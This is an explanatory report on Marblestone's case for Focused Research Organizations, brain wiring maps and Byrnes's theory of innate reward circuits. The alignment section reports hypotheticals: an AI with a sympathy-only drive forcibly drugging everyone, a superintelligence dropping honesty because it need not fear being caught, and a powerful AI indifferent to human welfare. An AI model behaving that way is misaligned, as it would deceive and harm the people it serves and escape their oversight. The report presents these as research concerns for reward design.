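# Focused Research Organizations and brain wiring maps as a route to the brain's algorithms for AI

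## 2016 to 2021: a hypothesis about the brain's training signals and a new kind of research organization

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist, argues that cheap wiring maps of whole mammalian brains would show how brains learn and how they generate their own reward signals, and that people who build AI or try to make it safe need to know both. He thinks universities, companies and government programs are all poorly suited to making such maps cheap, and that the job needs a Focused Research Organization (FRO), a nonprofit with a full-time team, a fixed lifetime and one defined technical goal, usually a tool or dataset for a whole field.

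Marblestone has a doctorate in biophysics from Harvard. He worked at MIT, at the brain-computer interface company Kernel and on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team before he co-founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that launches FROs, in 2021. He was its chief executive until he moved to an advisory role on December 1, 2026, according to Convergent Research's *A mission control for frontier technology*. The maps he wants do not exist. He and his collaborator Andrew Payne point out in the Institute for Progress' *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that neuroscientists have not mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammalian species.

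### Brains and trained networks in the same terms

A neuron is a cell that sends electrical pulses down a thin fiber, its axon, and passes signals to other neurons at junctions called synapses. Neuroscientists attribute much of learning to changes in the strength of synapses. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and the synapses that connect them, and connectomics is the work of making such maps. A molecularly annotated connectome also records cell types and the molecules present at synapses. One cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex holds some 200,000 cells, 523 million connections and 2.5 miles of axon, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. A whole mouse brain has several hundred times that volume.

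The Harvard biologist Jeff Lichtman and a co-author note that brains inherit their structure and also modify it through experience. Any map of a brain therefore shows a mix of inherited and learned structure. Marblestone is mostly interested in the inherited part, meaning the machinery that does the learning and the circuits that direct it.

His vocabulary for that machinery comes from AI. In *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he divided a trained network into its architecture (how many layers, what connects to what), its initial connection strengths, the learning rule that changes those strengths, and the training signal, which measures how well the network is doing. The data are a fifth part. AI researchers call the training signal a loss, cost or reward function.

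The standard learning rule relies on backpropagation, which computes, for each connection strength *w*, how much the total error *L* would change if *w* changed slightly. The rule then moves *w* a small step in the direction that lowers the error, replacing *w* with *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where η sets the size of the step. For a large language model in its main phase of training, the error at each position in a text is −log *p*(next token | all earlier tokens), where a token is a word or part of a word. The error is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Training uses this same error formula for every layer of the network throughout the phase.

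### Many training signals instead of one

Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, proposed that brains also learn by optimizing cost functions, but use many of them. They hypothesized that training signals differ between brain areas and change as the animal develops, and that learning happens inside specialized structures that evolution supplied, such as the hippocampus for memory.

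The argument for many signals is that a network that only models the statistics of its input won't necessarily learn the particular things an animal needs, in the order it needs them. Some of those things are only weakly reflected in the statistics. Indigo buntings, for instance, memorize the pattern of the night sky while still in the nest, long before they use it to migrate. A genome could in principle encode the finished skill, but Marblestone and colleagues suggest that it may be much more efficient to encode a cost function that lets the animal learn the skill quickly.

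Their best worked example, from a 2012 computer-vision study by Shimon Ullman and colleagues, is about hands. Ullman's program began with a crude, fixed detector for "mover" events, in which a hand shifts an object. The detector needs only a simple local calculation on image motion. A second module used the images it flagged to learn what hands look like when they are still. Once the program could find both hands and faces, it could learn the direction of someone's gaze by using the rule of thumb that faces tend to point toward hands. Marblestone and colleagues call such built-in hints "bootstrap cost functions". They suggest a similar process for faces, in which an innate detector for two dark dots above a line helps train an area that reads expressions.

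Ullman's program learned to do better than the crude detector that first trained it. The detector used only motion, while the trained modules used appearance and body position, and the different cues then corrected one another. This is good evidence that the mechanism can work, but not that infants use it. In 2016 psychologists were still trying to find out whether they do.

Marblestone and colleagues also argue that evolution can more easily improve a brain that keeps its learning rule separate from its cost functions. If the cortex has one general-purpose learning rule, any improvement to that rule helps every area, while a mutation that alters one area's cost function can improve that area without changing the rest. The rival view is that every cortical area has the same learning rule *and* the same objective, such as reducing prediction error, and that areas end up different only because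 they receive different inputs. Marblestone and colleagues concede that a visible difference between two areas does not show which view is right, since differing inputs could also produce it, and that it was "far from established" which brain processes come from optimizing anything. Some of their strongest biological evidence for many local training signals is from the fly's very small brain, where about twenty types of dopamine neuron reach separate compartments of a structure called the mushroom body and train separate classifiers for odors.

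In their 2016 paper, Marblestone and colleagues already called for large-scale brain maps to find out how the brain implements optimization, where its training signals originate and what they measure. They also predicted that each distinct cost function or learning rule would have its own molecularly identifiable cells or synapses, which is the reason for adding molecular annotation to the wiring. Maps were only part of their program. They listed four ways to test whether the brain optimizes cost functions at all. Three depend on recording neurons, tracking synapses over time or disturbing a circuit to see whether it recovers, none of which can be done with a static map. Only the fourth, stimulating the connections that carry error signals, starts from knowledge of the wiring.

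The 2016 paper predicted that machine learning would move toward many cost functions. Language models instead got remarkably far on next-token prediction, with further training signals added in later stages, which counts against any claim that broad competence requires a large innate set of cost functions. It is weaker evidence about brains, because a child learns from a tiny fraction of the text. Marblestone still holds the view, which he calls a "personal hunch". He argues that AI researchers like mathematically simple loss functions, while evolution may have written the equivalent of a lot of code into the brain's. Patel suggested to him that the real difference might lie in how brains represent sights, sounds and words. Marblestone replied that nobody can separate these explanations while the brain's learning rule, and even the connections between its areas, remain unknown. That is a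 fair answer, but it is also an admission that the hypothesis has gone a decade without a decisive test.

### Why a new kind of organization

The idea of the FRO came from the same circle of people. According to the MIT Media Lab's *Former MIT researchers advance a new model for innovation*, it grew out of talks among researchers, most of whom worked on brain mapping in Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT. Marblestone told MIT that trying to start large brain-mapping projects had convinced the group that medium-sized engineering teams had nowhere to go for support.

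Rodriques and Marblestone (2020), in *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*, turned this into a proposal to the next US administration, with brain mapping first on the list of suitable fields. They argued that academic science rewards individual credit, so a lab has little reason to put a dozen people on one instrument for five years. Companies are good at teamwork, but a tool that benefits everyone is hard to sell at a profit. Government agencies could pay for such tools, but outside defense they mostly give the work to scattered university labs and contractors. Even DARPA, the US defense research agency that many reformers admire, has a single program manager coordinate outside teams. Very large public projects escape these problems, but Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick, a co-founder of Convergent, call them "rare one-offs" in *Field Notes on Moving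 Focused Research Organizations Forward* (2025). *A New Model for Science* (2022), a British briefing paper from The Entrepreneurs Network, describes a suitable project as too big for one lab, too complex for a loose collaboration of labs, and not profitable enough for a start-up.

An FRO is organized much like a start-up, with a chief executive or chief technologist in charge and a full-time core staff. Academics serve only as advisers. The 2020 proposal asked for 16 FROs over four years at a total of about $1 billion. Each would receive $25–75 million over five to seven years, roughly ten times a typical academic grant. In 2022, *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, a comment in *Nature* by Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, widened the range to $20–100 million over about five years. It gave concrete examples of milestones, such as a tenfold gain in measurement resolution.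 Convergent's first FROs were smaller, with budgets of $20–50 million, 10 to 30 employees and terms of three to seven years.

Rodriques and Marblestone proposed a fixed end date to prevent mission drift and what they call "organizational aging". They would allow renewal only if an extension was expected to have as much impact as the original investment. When an FRO ends, it licenses or publishes its intellectual property, and a company, a larger public project or a permanent facility may take over its work.

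### What FROs have delivered, and the objections

Since 2021, Convergent Research has secured almost $400 million from more than 30 donors and launched almost a dozen FROs. E11 Bio is the one that works on brain mapping. Another, the Parallel Squared Technology Institute, works on proteomics, the large-scale measurement of proteins. Marblestone and Gamick report that it has described methods that let a lab run nearly 30 times as many samples in parallel. [C]Worthy builds models for quantifying carbon removal from the ocean and distributes them with an established climate-data nonprofit.

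Marblestone and Gamick also point to Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematical proofs that has become central to AI theorem proving. Convergent saw its importance early and supports an FRO to develop it. But Lean began at Microsoft Research in 2013, so it is hard to say how much of its success is due to the FRO model.

Governments have started to copy the format. In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) reviewed nearly 100 applications with Convergent and took five teams into a residency. ARIA (2026) now describes a small national group of FROs: Meridial, Echo Labs and Bind Research. In the United States, the National Science Foundation has announced a pilot called Tech Labs, worth up to $1 billion. The Federation of American Scientists' *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs* traces the pilot back to the 2020 proposal. This shows that funders like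 the idea, but it is much harder to establish whether the format produces better tools than the same money would elsewhere.

Rodriques and Marblestone proposed that a program manager choose the goals instead of a committee of peer reviewers, so that projects without a consensus behind them could go ahead. Convergent now gathers ideas through open calls, workshops and structured questions to scientists, and it screens out projects that existing institutions could do. These steps widen the pool of ideas, but Convergent and its donors still make the final choice. Outside judgment would be more useful for brain mapping than for most of the portfolio, because brain mapping was the founders' own field.

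Convergent asks each FRO to plan from the outset for when its funding ends, because a tool that nobody maintains soon loses its users. The work might pass to a permanent foundation, a state-supported home, a company or some mixture, and each FRO recruits a committee of outside experts to help with the handover. The plan is sensible but mostly untried, since the first FROs were only beginning this transition by late 2025.

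The most telling change in the founders' own account seems to me to be in how FROs set goals. In 2020, quantitative metrics or concrete design goals were supposed to drive each FRO. By 2025, Marblestone and Gamick had found that nobody can forecast the right milestones years ahead. They now advise a fixed long-range aim, with near-term goals that the team revises several times a year, and they keep explicit points at which to abandon a project. Most people who have run a research team would probably find this reasonable, and the Institute for Progress' *Fund Organizations, Not Projects* (2022) criticizes federal agencies for milestone-bound grants that discourage risky work. But outsiders lose a simple way to tell when an FRO has failed. That matters because most of the published evidence on how FROs perform comes from the people who founded them, with no comparison group.

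The chemist Corin Wagen (2023) expressed skepticism about FROs in a self-declared sarcastic proposal, *For-Profit Micro Focused Research Organizations*. His point was that a small FRO run for profit is a start-up. The reply is the 2020 argument that investors will not pay for a tool whose benefits mostly go to other people, and it applies only to fields where that is true.

### The Human Genome Project as a model

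Advocates of FROs often compare them to the Human Genome Project, the public effort that produced the first human genome sequence in 2003. The comparison has two parts, and one is stronger than the other.

Like an FRO, the genome project had a defined product that a whole field could use, but it differed in most other respects. It cost about $3 billion by the usual estimate, and an FRO's budget of $20–50 million is less than 2 percent of that. Some twenty centers in six countries did the sequencing, which is closer to the distributed collaboration that Rodriques and Marblestone criticize than to their single team under one roof. Their own claim is more modest than the slogan, since they wrote that some FROs would lay the engineering foundations for later government programs on the scale of the genome project. On that reading, a brain-mapping FRO would make the method cheap, and a later government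 program would pay for the map.

The cost curve is the more attractive half. Marblestone and Gamick measure the cost of sequencing a million DNA bases, which fell over two decades from more than $5,000 to less than a penny, a factor of over 500,000. A human genome has about three billion bases, so the cost of one pass through it fell from some $15 million to about $30. (A usable genome takes around thirty passes.) The fall is also enormous by the more popular measure, a roughly million-fold drop from $3 billion, but that measure is less clean because it compares the budget of an entire project, including years of method development, with the later price of a single genome.

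Marblestone and Gamick attribute it to "a fortuitous mixture" of the government project, academic discovery and industry innovation. An FRO can do some of the work of the government project and academic research, but industry's role is harder to reproduce for brain mapping. Companies kept investing because customers kept buying, for medicine, drug screening, species identification and many other uses, and because every new patient, tumor or water sample required another order. Connectomics has no comparable market today. Mapping a brain at the level of synapses requires removing the tissue, so living patients can't order a map of their own brains, and a single good mouse connectome can serve thousands of laboratories.

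The 2020 proposal more or less grants this, since it offers brain mapping as a field for FROs, whose purpose is to produce what industry "cannot rapidly monetize". The difficulty of making money quickly from brain mapping makes it a good candidate for an FRO, but also makes a later price collapse like the one in sequencing less likely. Demand could still appear, most plausibly from research on brain disorders, where a company might want to compare many diseased and healthy brains. Marblestone and Gamick suggest that a brain-mapping technology could pass into a large public connectome project. That project would be one big customer, enough to pay for a map and perhaps for one round of cost reduction, but much less demand than sequencing had.

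### The Gap Map

In April 2025 Convergent Research released the *Fundamental Development Gap Map v1.0*, a public database of the bottlenecks it thinks hold science back. The database covers 20 fields and draws on hundreds of conversations with scientists and others. It links three types of entry. An "R&D gap" is a problem that slows a field. A "foundational capability" is a mid-sized tool, technology or dataset that could close the gap. "Resources" are the organizations, papers, roadmaps and proposals that are already relevant to that capability. Convergent Research says the map is neither a comprehensive survey nor a prioritized roadmap, so a project's inclusion does not mean it was chosen over competing projects.

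Convergent Research's *Neuroscience* page lists four gaps. Researchers lack affordable, molecularly annotated wiring maps, have poor access to much of the living human brain, use laboratory models that often fail to capture human brain function, and struggle to record large networks neuron by neuron in a living animal. The page links the wiring gap to a capability called *Scalable, Anatomically and Molecularly Dense Brain Mapping Technology*, and links that capability to existing work, including the functional map of mouse visual cortex. The entry also credits the US National Institutes of Health, whose BRAIN Initiative funds both a cell atlas and a connectivity program. Would-be founders and skeptical funders can use this list of existing work to consider what an FRO would add.

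Most of the wiring entry is about cost, basic neuroscience and brain disorders. In the only sentence about AI, Convergent suggests that wiring maps could be fundamental to working out how to make "brain-like" AI safe. The suggestion is tentative, and it doesn't cover AI systems that aren't much like brains.

The database also approaches the same idea from the AI side. Under the gap about AI systems that behave unpredictably or "go rogue", Convergent Research's *Understanding Neural Design Principles of Social Instincts* proposes studying how the brain produces human social instincts, so that designers could build AI that interprets and emulates human social behavior safely. Two of its three resources are from an introduction to the safety of brain-like AI by Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who works on how innate circuits could teach a learning brain. The database's acknowledgments include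 both Byrnes and Kording. The Gap Map therefore clearly shows what this group of researchers believes, but it is weak independent support for those beliefs.

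## 2022 to 2026: how innate circuits could teach a learning brain

The 2016 hypothesis did not explain how the many innate training signals it proposed could respond to things that no ancestor ever met. Marblestone has since adopted an answer from Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at the Astera Institute, who set out his theory in a series of online posts from 2022 onward. Marblestone explains the theory to general readers in *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk.

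### Two subsystems

Byrnes sorts brain regions by whether they "learn from scratch". Those that do make up the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of the series that he revised in January 2026, he estimates that this subsystem accounts for more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume. Genes supply its learning algorithms and general layout, but its adjustable parameters start out random. Its outputs are therefore useless early in life, perhaps no more than twitches.

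The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. The hypothalamus is a small structure at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, temperature and hormones, and the brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord. Byrnes compares the subsystem's contents to what programmers call business logic, such as the part of a tax program that lists which form each state requires. One equally specific rule in the brain produces goosebumps in the cold, and another makes an underfed animal feel hungry, makes food more rewarding and slows growth.

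Some of these rules act directly on the body, which is useful when a behavior has to work from birth or when a single mistake could be fatal. Others send training signals to the learning subsystem. According to Byrnes, these signals are the main reason a squirrel learns to bury nuts and a person learns to seek status, although both have a similar kind of cortex. In the same way, one machine-learning algorithm can master either chess or Go, depending on its reward and data.

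The steering subsystem also needs its own senses. Mice run from a dark shape that expands in the upper part of their visual field, since it is often a diving bird. Genes can't attach that response to cells in the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its patterns from experience and the genome doesn't determine which cells, if any, will come to represent an expanding dark shape. The response needs a detector that is present from the start, and Byrnes places it in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that processes vision separately from the cortex. Taste and smell have similar double pathways.

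Byrnes thinks both subsystems are ancient and evolved together, since the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had forerunners of the cortex as well as a brainstem and hypothalamus. He acknowledges that his model resembles the "triune brain", but he rejects that discredited theory's claim that evolution stacked a mammalian brain on top of a reptilian one.

### How genes could reward an unfamiliar concept

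Marblestone's example is the shame he would feel after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. An innate circuit may be able to detect a face, but none detects "important scientist". As with the diving bird, genes can't specify which cortical cells will represent the scientist. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad coined the term "symbol grounding problem" for the general question of how symbols in a mind get attached to things in the world. Byrnes writes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that this version of the problem had stumped him since 2019.

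His proposed solution is the Thought Assessor, a learned circuit that predicts one signal of the steering subsystem from the concepts active in the learning subsystem. Marblestone explained it to Patel using the example of a spider. When something small, dark and fast moves toward your body, the superior colliculus detects the movement and you flinch, without using any concept of a spider. A group of hypothalamic neurons becomes active when you flinch, and there may also be a negative reward.

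Meanwhile your cortex represents much more about the scene, such as the spider, the chair it was on and the room. A Thought Assessor for flinching receives input from many of these cortical cells and learns to predict the flinch from what was active a fraction of a second to a few seconds earlier. When a flinch comes, or fails to come, the circuit strengthens the inputs that would have improved its prediction and weakens the others. If somebody later tells you there is a spider on your back, the words activate the same spider concept, and the Thought Assessor predicts a flinch even though you haven't seen one. The steering subsystem can then use that prediction when it computes the next reward.

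A small calculation, with numbers invented for this report, shows how the circuit picks out the right concept. Suppose the predictor has two inputs, "spider concept" and "chair", each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. Its prediction *p* is the sum of the weights of the inputs that are present. Both weights start at 0. After each event, every weight *w* with input *x* changes to *w* + 0.5·(*f* − *p*)·*x*, where *f* is 1 if a flinch occurred and 0 if not, and 0.5 is the learning rate.

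| Event | Prediction | Flinch | Error | Spider weight after | Chair weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider and chair | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chair alone | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Spider and chair | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Chair alone | 0.38 | 0 | −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

The word "spider" alone now produces a prediction of 0.63, compared with 0.19 for a chair. More rounds would bring the weights toward 1 and 0. This result depends largely on the cortex already having a concept that responds to both the word and the sight of a spider, and on the events including chairs without spiders. If every chair had come with a spider, both weights would have stayed at 0.5. A Thought Assessor finds whatever predicts the innate reaction in one animal's experience, which isn't always what made the reaction useful in evolution.

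For social concepts, the innate signals would be crude cues of friendliness or status, and the predictors would find the learned concepts that go with them. Byrnes proposes, for example, that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when an animal detects mild signs of danger but is otherwise safe, as in tickling or peekaboo. A Thought Assessor could then learn to predict laughter from increasingly abstract mixtures of threat and safety, including jokes. He expects hundreds or thousands of such predictors, one of which estimates how rewarding a thought is overall.

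The location of the Thought Assessors is less clear. Marblestone told Patel in 2025 that parts of the cortex or the amygdala do the predicting, while his essay places the circuits mainly in the "extended striatum". The May 2026 version of Byrnes's paper on social instincts relies on supervised learning in the amygdala. The disagreement may be partly about labels, because some anatomists class certain nuclei of the amygdala as striatum-like. But the cortex is a different region, and anyone looking for Thought Assessors in a wiring map will need a more definite prediction.

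### The cell-type evidence

Marblestone's broadest evidence is a census of cell types in the mouse brain. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) measured gene activity in 4,388,420 cell nuclei from 92 dissected locations in 55 mice. They sorted the nuclei into clusters and kept splitting each cluster as long as at least three marker genes distinguished the parts. This produced 4,998 clusters, 97 percent of them neuronal.

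They then measured gene activity across thin slices of one hemisphere of another mouse brain, which let them place 1,937 of the clusters. For each small structure, they counted the cell types needed to account for 95 percent of the mapped spots. Diversity was highest in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus, the pons and the medulla. The midbrain, pons and medulla make up the brainstem, so all four regions belong to Byrnes's steering subsystem.

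Fei Chen and Evan Macosko, the atlas's last two authors, later built an argument on this pattern in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026). They compared the number of neurons (*N*) in each region of the mouse brain with the number of cell types (*T*) there, and describe the relation as a power law, *T* ∝ *N*^α. If α were 0.5, a region with 100 times as many neurons would have only ten times as many types. In learning regions α is below 1, and in steering regions it is above 1. They conclude that the cortex and similar structures gain capacity by copying the same units, much as engineers enlarge a neural network, while the steering subsystem needs new cell types for new jobs.

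Chen and Macosko's paper is a review and a proposal, with no new experiment. They credit Byrnes with the subsystem idea and thank Marblestone for conversations, so their reading of the atlas isn't independent support for the theory. The atlas data are independent support, since nobody collected them to test the theory, and finding the highest diversity in the cortex would have counted against it.

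But other explanations fit the pattern about as well. The simplest is that the lower brain needs many cell types to run the body. Chen and Macosko give the example of swallowing, in which a circuit in the medulla coordinates dozens of muscles in sequence and adjusts to breathing and to the contents of the mouth and stomach. They count hundreds of such behaviors. Byrnes's steering subsystem includes reflexes, so this explanation doesn't contradict him, but a brain could have all that diversity and only a handful of training signals. Neuron types can be diverse for other reasons, as in the retina, which has dozens of types that process images.

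A second possibility is that some of the diversity reflects where a cell came from. *A lineage-based model of scalable positional information in vertebrate brain development* analyzes gene activity in developing mice and zebrafish, and proposes that cells inherit information about their position through their lineage. If adult neurons keep traces of this information, a region with many small parts could yield many clusters whose cells do similar things. The atlas has evidence for and against this. The smallest sets of genes that identify its clusters are rich in transcription factors, which control other genes and help set a cell's identity during development. But these sets are even richer in neuropeptides, which neurons use as signals, and this suggests that the clusters do differ in function.

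The clustering method also matters, because a rule that requires three discrete markers tends to miss gradual variation. Chen and Macosko accept that cortical areas differ modestly in cell proportions and gene activity. They also list the thalamus among the most diverse regions, whereas Byrnes counted it among the learning parts in 2023.

In the atlas, Langlieb and colleagues found only 13 clusters of dopamine neurons, the cells best known for carrying reward signals. That is a little awkward for the theory, because dopamine cells clearly account for little of the lower brain's great diversity. Still, neurons of one type can carry different signals if they receive different inputs, and other kinds of neuron can carry training signals too. A sharper test would be to silence one of the rare cell types only while an animal is learning, and see whether the animal's behavior still differs after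 the silencing ends.

### Evidence from circuits that motivate and reward

Experiments on particular circuits bear more directly on motivation. Marblestone's Asterisk essay describes work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that contribute to the unpleasant state caused by isolation. That state drives a mouse to seek company and to interact more when it finds some. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a different set of hypothalamic neurons that combine the animal's internal drive with social contact to control mating. The loneliness circuit looks more like a source of training signals than the mating circuit, which, as Marblestone describes it, could simply control a behavior.

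Chen and Macosko add evidence from stimulation. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells can produce thirst, itch or nausea. Case studies report despair, shame and reckless generosity in patients stimulated in the midbrain or hypothalamus. These results show that activity in the steering subsystem can cause a complex emotion, but not how the thought of a disappointed colleague triggers that activity.

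Chen and Macosko acknowledge that puberty, body fat and dominance all change the steering subsystem, so it is not entirely fixed. One study they cite traces a change in an innate social behavior to the strengthening of synapses in the hypothalamus. They compare such changes to updating a variable in a program rather than training a network. That may be right, but it makes the boundary between the steering and learning subsystems a matter of degree.

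The fruit fly has roughly 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which respond to combinations of the fly's internal states and to some external cues. Marblestone had already cited them in 2016. Byrnes adds that odor signals go both to the mushroom body, where the fly learns associations, and to the lateral horn. This matches his claim that each subsystem needs its own senses. Still, 20 kinds of signal in an insect are far fewer than the hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors he proposes for mammals.

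Songbirds offer the closest example of the theory's most distinctive claim, that rewards can depend on learned content. A young bird memorizes an older tutor's song and then practices thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond according to whether a note is closer to the tutor's song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signal and the bird performs its current version of the song. The reward therefore depends on the social situation and on a memory that no gene could contain.

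Marblestone suggests that the bird first builds "something like" a Thought Assessor for how well its song matches a stored memory. The resemblance is only partial, because a Thought Assessor predicts an innate reaction, while the songbird's circuit compares a sound with a memory, an ability that may have evolved specifically for song.

### Social instincts as an example of reward design

Byrnes is mainly interested in AI safety. He expects researchers to eventually build brain-like AI that plans using a model of the world and keeps learning from rewards. Its programmers could write any reward function they liked. He argues that intelligence would not automatically make such an AI kind, because some high-functioning sociopaths understand the world well but seem to lack the usual social instincts. *Reward Function Design* describes those instincts as an apparent "existence proof" that a reward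 function can produce an agent that isn't ruthless.

Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, from July 2026, discusses two candidate drives. "Sympathy Reward" is positive when you think a friend feels pleasure and negative when you think the friend feels displeasure. Byrnes thinks that a very powerful AI with this drive alone could end up strapping everybody to a table on a heroin drip. "Approval Reward" applies when the other person is thinking about *you*. In people it develops into pride, honesty and respect for norms, and he hopes it would restrain the first drive.

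Byrnes isn't sure it would. People may be honest partly because they can imagine getting caught, which a superintelligence would have little reason to fear. An AI might also sympathize with too few beings, or with objects such as teddy bears. For these reasons, and because human instincts include bloodlust and status-seeking, he doesn't want engineers to copy them wholesale. Human drives also developed in human bodies and cultures.

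Chen and Macosko also note that human drives for rich food and social approval often misfire in a world of processed sugar and social media. The brain's reward system is therefore an example of successful reward design mainly under the conditions in which it evolved, and advanced AI would create very different conditions.

Marblestone warns against overselling the brain as a near-term route to alignment, and grants that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to an artificial superintelligence. He also says that Byrnes's model has little to offer AI safety if large language models prove sufficient for general intelligence. He told Patel that the theory is "very speculative" and that it is hard to name the exact next experiment. He writes that testing it without a more unified map of the brain would be "something of a fishing expedition".

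### Which part of the brain to understand first

In 2023 Byrnes argued that people who worry about AI should want connectomics to advance, though for a different reason than Marblestone's. He wants scientists to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem before the cortex, ideally long before. If they understood the cortex first, engineers would have powerful learning algorithms before anyone knew how to give them a drive such as compassion. A delay in understanding the cortex would also give alignment researchers more time. He thought neuroscience was going the wrong way, because nearly all the researchers with a talent for algorithms were studying the cortex and other learning regions. They asked how rewards change the learner but seldom how the brain computes those rewards.

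Byrnes argued that better wiring maps would improve the order in which researchers come to understand the brain's parts, because the maps would help much more with the hypothalamus and brainstem than with the cortex. A map of the cortex mostly records connections that learning has already shaped, so it gives only indirect information about the learning rule. Neuroscientists have also already written extensively about cortical structure. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of idiosyncratic circuits, and researchers have mostly mapped only those relevant to a disease, such as the hunger circuits involved in obesity. Cheap maps would supply the missing data in bulk, although people would still have to interpret them and run follow-up experiments. Byrnes would prefer maps that include neuropeptides and their receptors, and that come from human brains, since human social drives may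 differ even from those of chimpanzees.

Marblestone hopes that maps will also reveal how brains learn. But the more they do, the weaker Byrnes's safety argument becomes, because the same maps would help researchers understand the cortex sooner, which he wants to delay.

Byrnes saw a second benefit in whole brain emulation, the simulation of a particular brain on a computer, though he doubted it would arrive before other forms of advanced AI. In the comments under his post, one reader suggested that an AI could study an emulated person to infer human values, even if the emulation ran too slowly for other uses. Another pointed out that scientists have had the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* for decades and still can't emulate it. Byrnes replied that the hard part with the worm is getting from a map to an emulation.

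A software engineer in a connectomics laboratory at Princeton agreed that maps might be most useful outside the cortex, but objected to Byrnes's remark that it was "not crazy to hope for" whole primate maps in the 2020s. The engineer thought even a mouse map within about a decade was somewhat optimistic, largely because people have to proofread the automated tracing and correct its errors. Byrnes answered that he had expressed a hope, not a forecast, and pointed to E11 Bio's neuron barcodes, which he thought might scale better.

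He still wants the maps, and in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025) he writes that his account of social instincts needs much more work, "especially connectomic and other experimental data". But in his July 2026 notes, he assumes the order of discovery he had hoped to avoid. In that scenario, somebody has already worked out how the cortex produces intelligence and has built a powerful AI with no regard for human welfare, other groups will probably do the same within a year or two, and the programmers are only now asking what reward function to write.

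## 2021 to 2026: making a whole mouse brain affordable to map

Marblestone and Byrnes want maps of whole mammalian brains, but the largest complete maps so far are of fruit flies. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, roughly 400 times as many as a male fly's entire nervous system. Some technical problems are still unsolved, such as keeping every fragile slice of tissue intact. The biggest obstacle is cost, most of which goes to paying people to correct the software's mistakes.

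### The standard method and its results

The finest axons are thinner than a wavelength of visible light, so an ordinary light microscope blurs neighboring axons together. Electron microscopes avoid this problem, and *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) describes two ways of using them. In one, an automated cutter slices stained tissue into sections about a thousandth as thick as a hair, and the microscope images them in order. In the other, the microscope scans the top of a solid block, a machine removes a thin layer, and the microscope scans the fresh surface. Software then aligns the images into a three-dimensional volume. Neural networks trained on hand-labeled examples trace each neuron through the volume and find the synapses.

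The software makes two kinds of error that proofreaders have to correct. A split breaks one neuron into pieces, and a merge joins pieces of different neurons.

The first complete map of an adult fly's brain, published in 2024, contains 139,255 neurons. Davi Bock's laboratory took the 21 million images used to make it, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Proofreading the map took an estimated 33 person-years. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* credits this work to 287 researchers in more than 76 laboratories and to volunteers from the public.

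Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, went further and mapped a male fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. Seven microscopes ran for 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimeters, and proofreading 166,691 neurons took about 44 person-years. Google Research, one of the partners, called this the largest brain map to date in its September 2026 announcement, *A connectomics milestone*. "Complete" refers to the neurons, not every fine branch. Only about 40 percent of the detected connections have a proofread neuron at both ends, which is in line with earlier fly maps.

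*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the main achievement in mammals, a map of one cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex. The team cut the tissue into 27,972 slices, working in shifts around the clock for 12 days so that someone could stop the machine before it ruined several slices in a row. Five microscopes then took about six months to produce two petabytes of images. Cutting and imaging faults still forced the team to divide the volume into two parts. Software has traced the whole volume, but people have thoroughly proofread only a small share of its neurons.

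Tracing that hasn't been proofread can be very misleading. According to *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics*, the original tracing of this volume contained over 10,000 pairs of neurons that seemed strongly connected, with four or more synapses between them. About 97 percent of those pairs were merge errors.

### Why proofreading dominates the cost

Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) point out in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* that comprehensively tracing about 1,500 mouse neurons took years of human revision and more than a million manual fixes. That is roughly 670 fixes per neuron, and at the same rate 70 million neurons would need some 47 billion.

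This extrapolation is crude. It may be too low because many axons leave the cubic millimeter, so nobody had to follow them to their ends, as a whole-brain map would require. It may be too high for three reasons. More than half of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are much smaller than the cortical cells in the sample. Fixing a merge repairs two neurons, so multiplying a per-neuron count by every neuron in the brain counts some fixes twice. The estimate also doesn't account for improvements in the software.

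*Scaling up connectomics*, the summary of a 2023 report by the British research charity Wellcome, gives a lower estimate of about 100,000 person-years for a mouse brain. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is just under three hours per neuron, compared with about half an hour in the 2024 fly map. The 47 billion fixes would take about 390,000 person-years, assuming one minute each. The two estimates differ by a factor of four, but neither amount of work is affordable.

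### What the published prices cover

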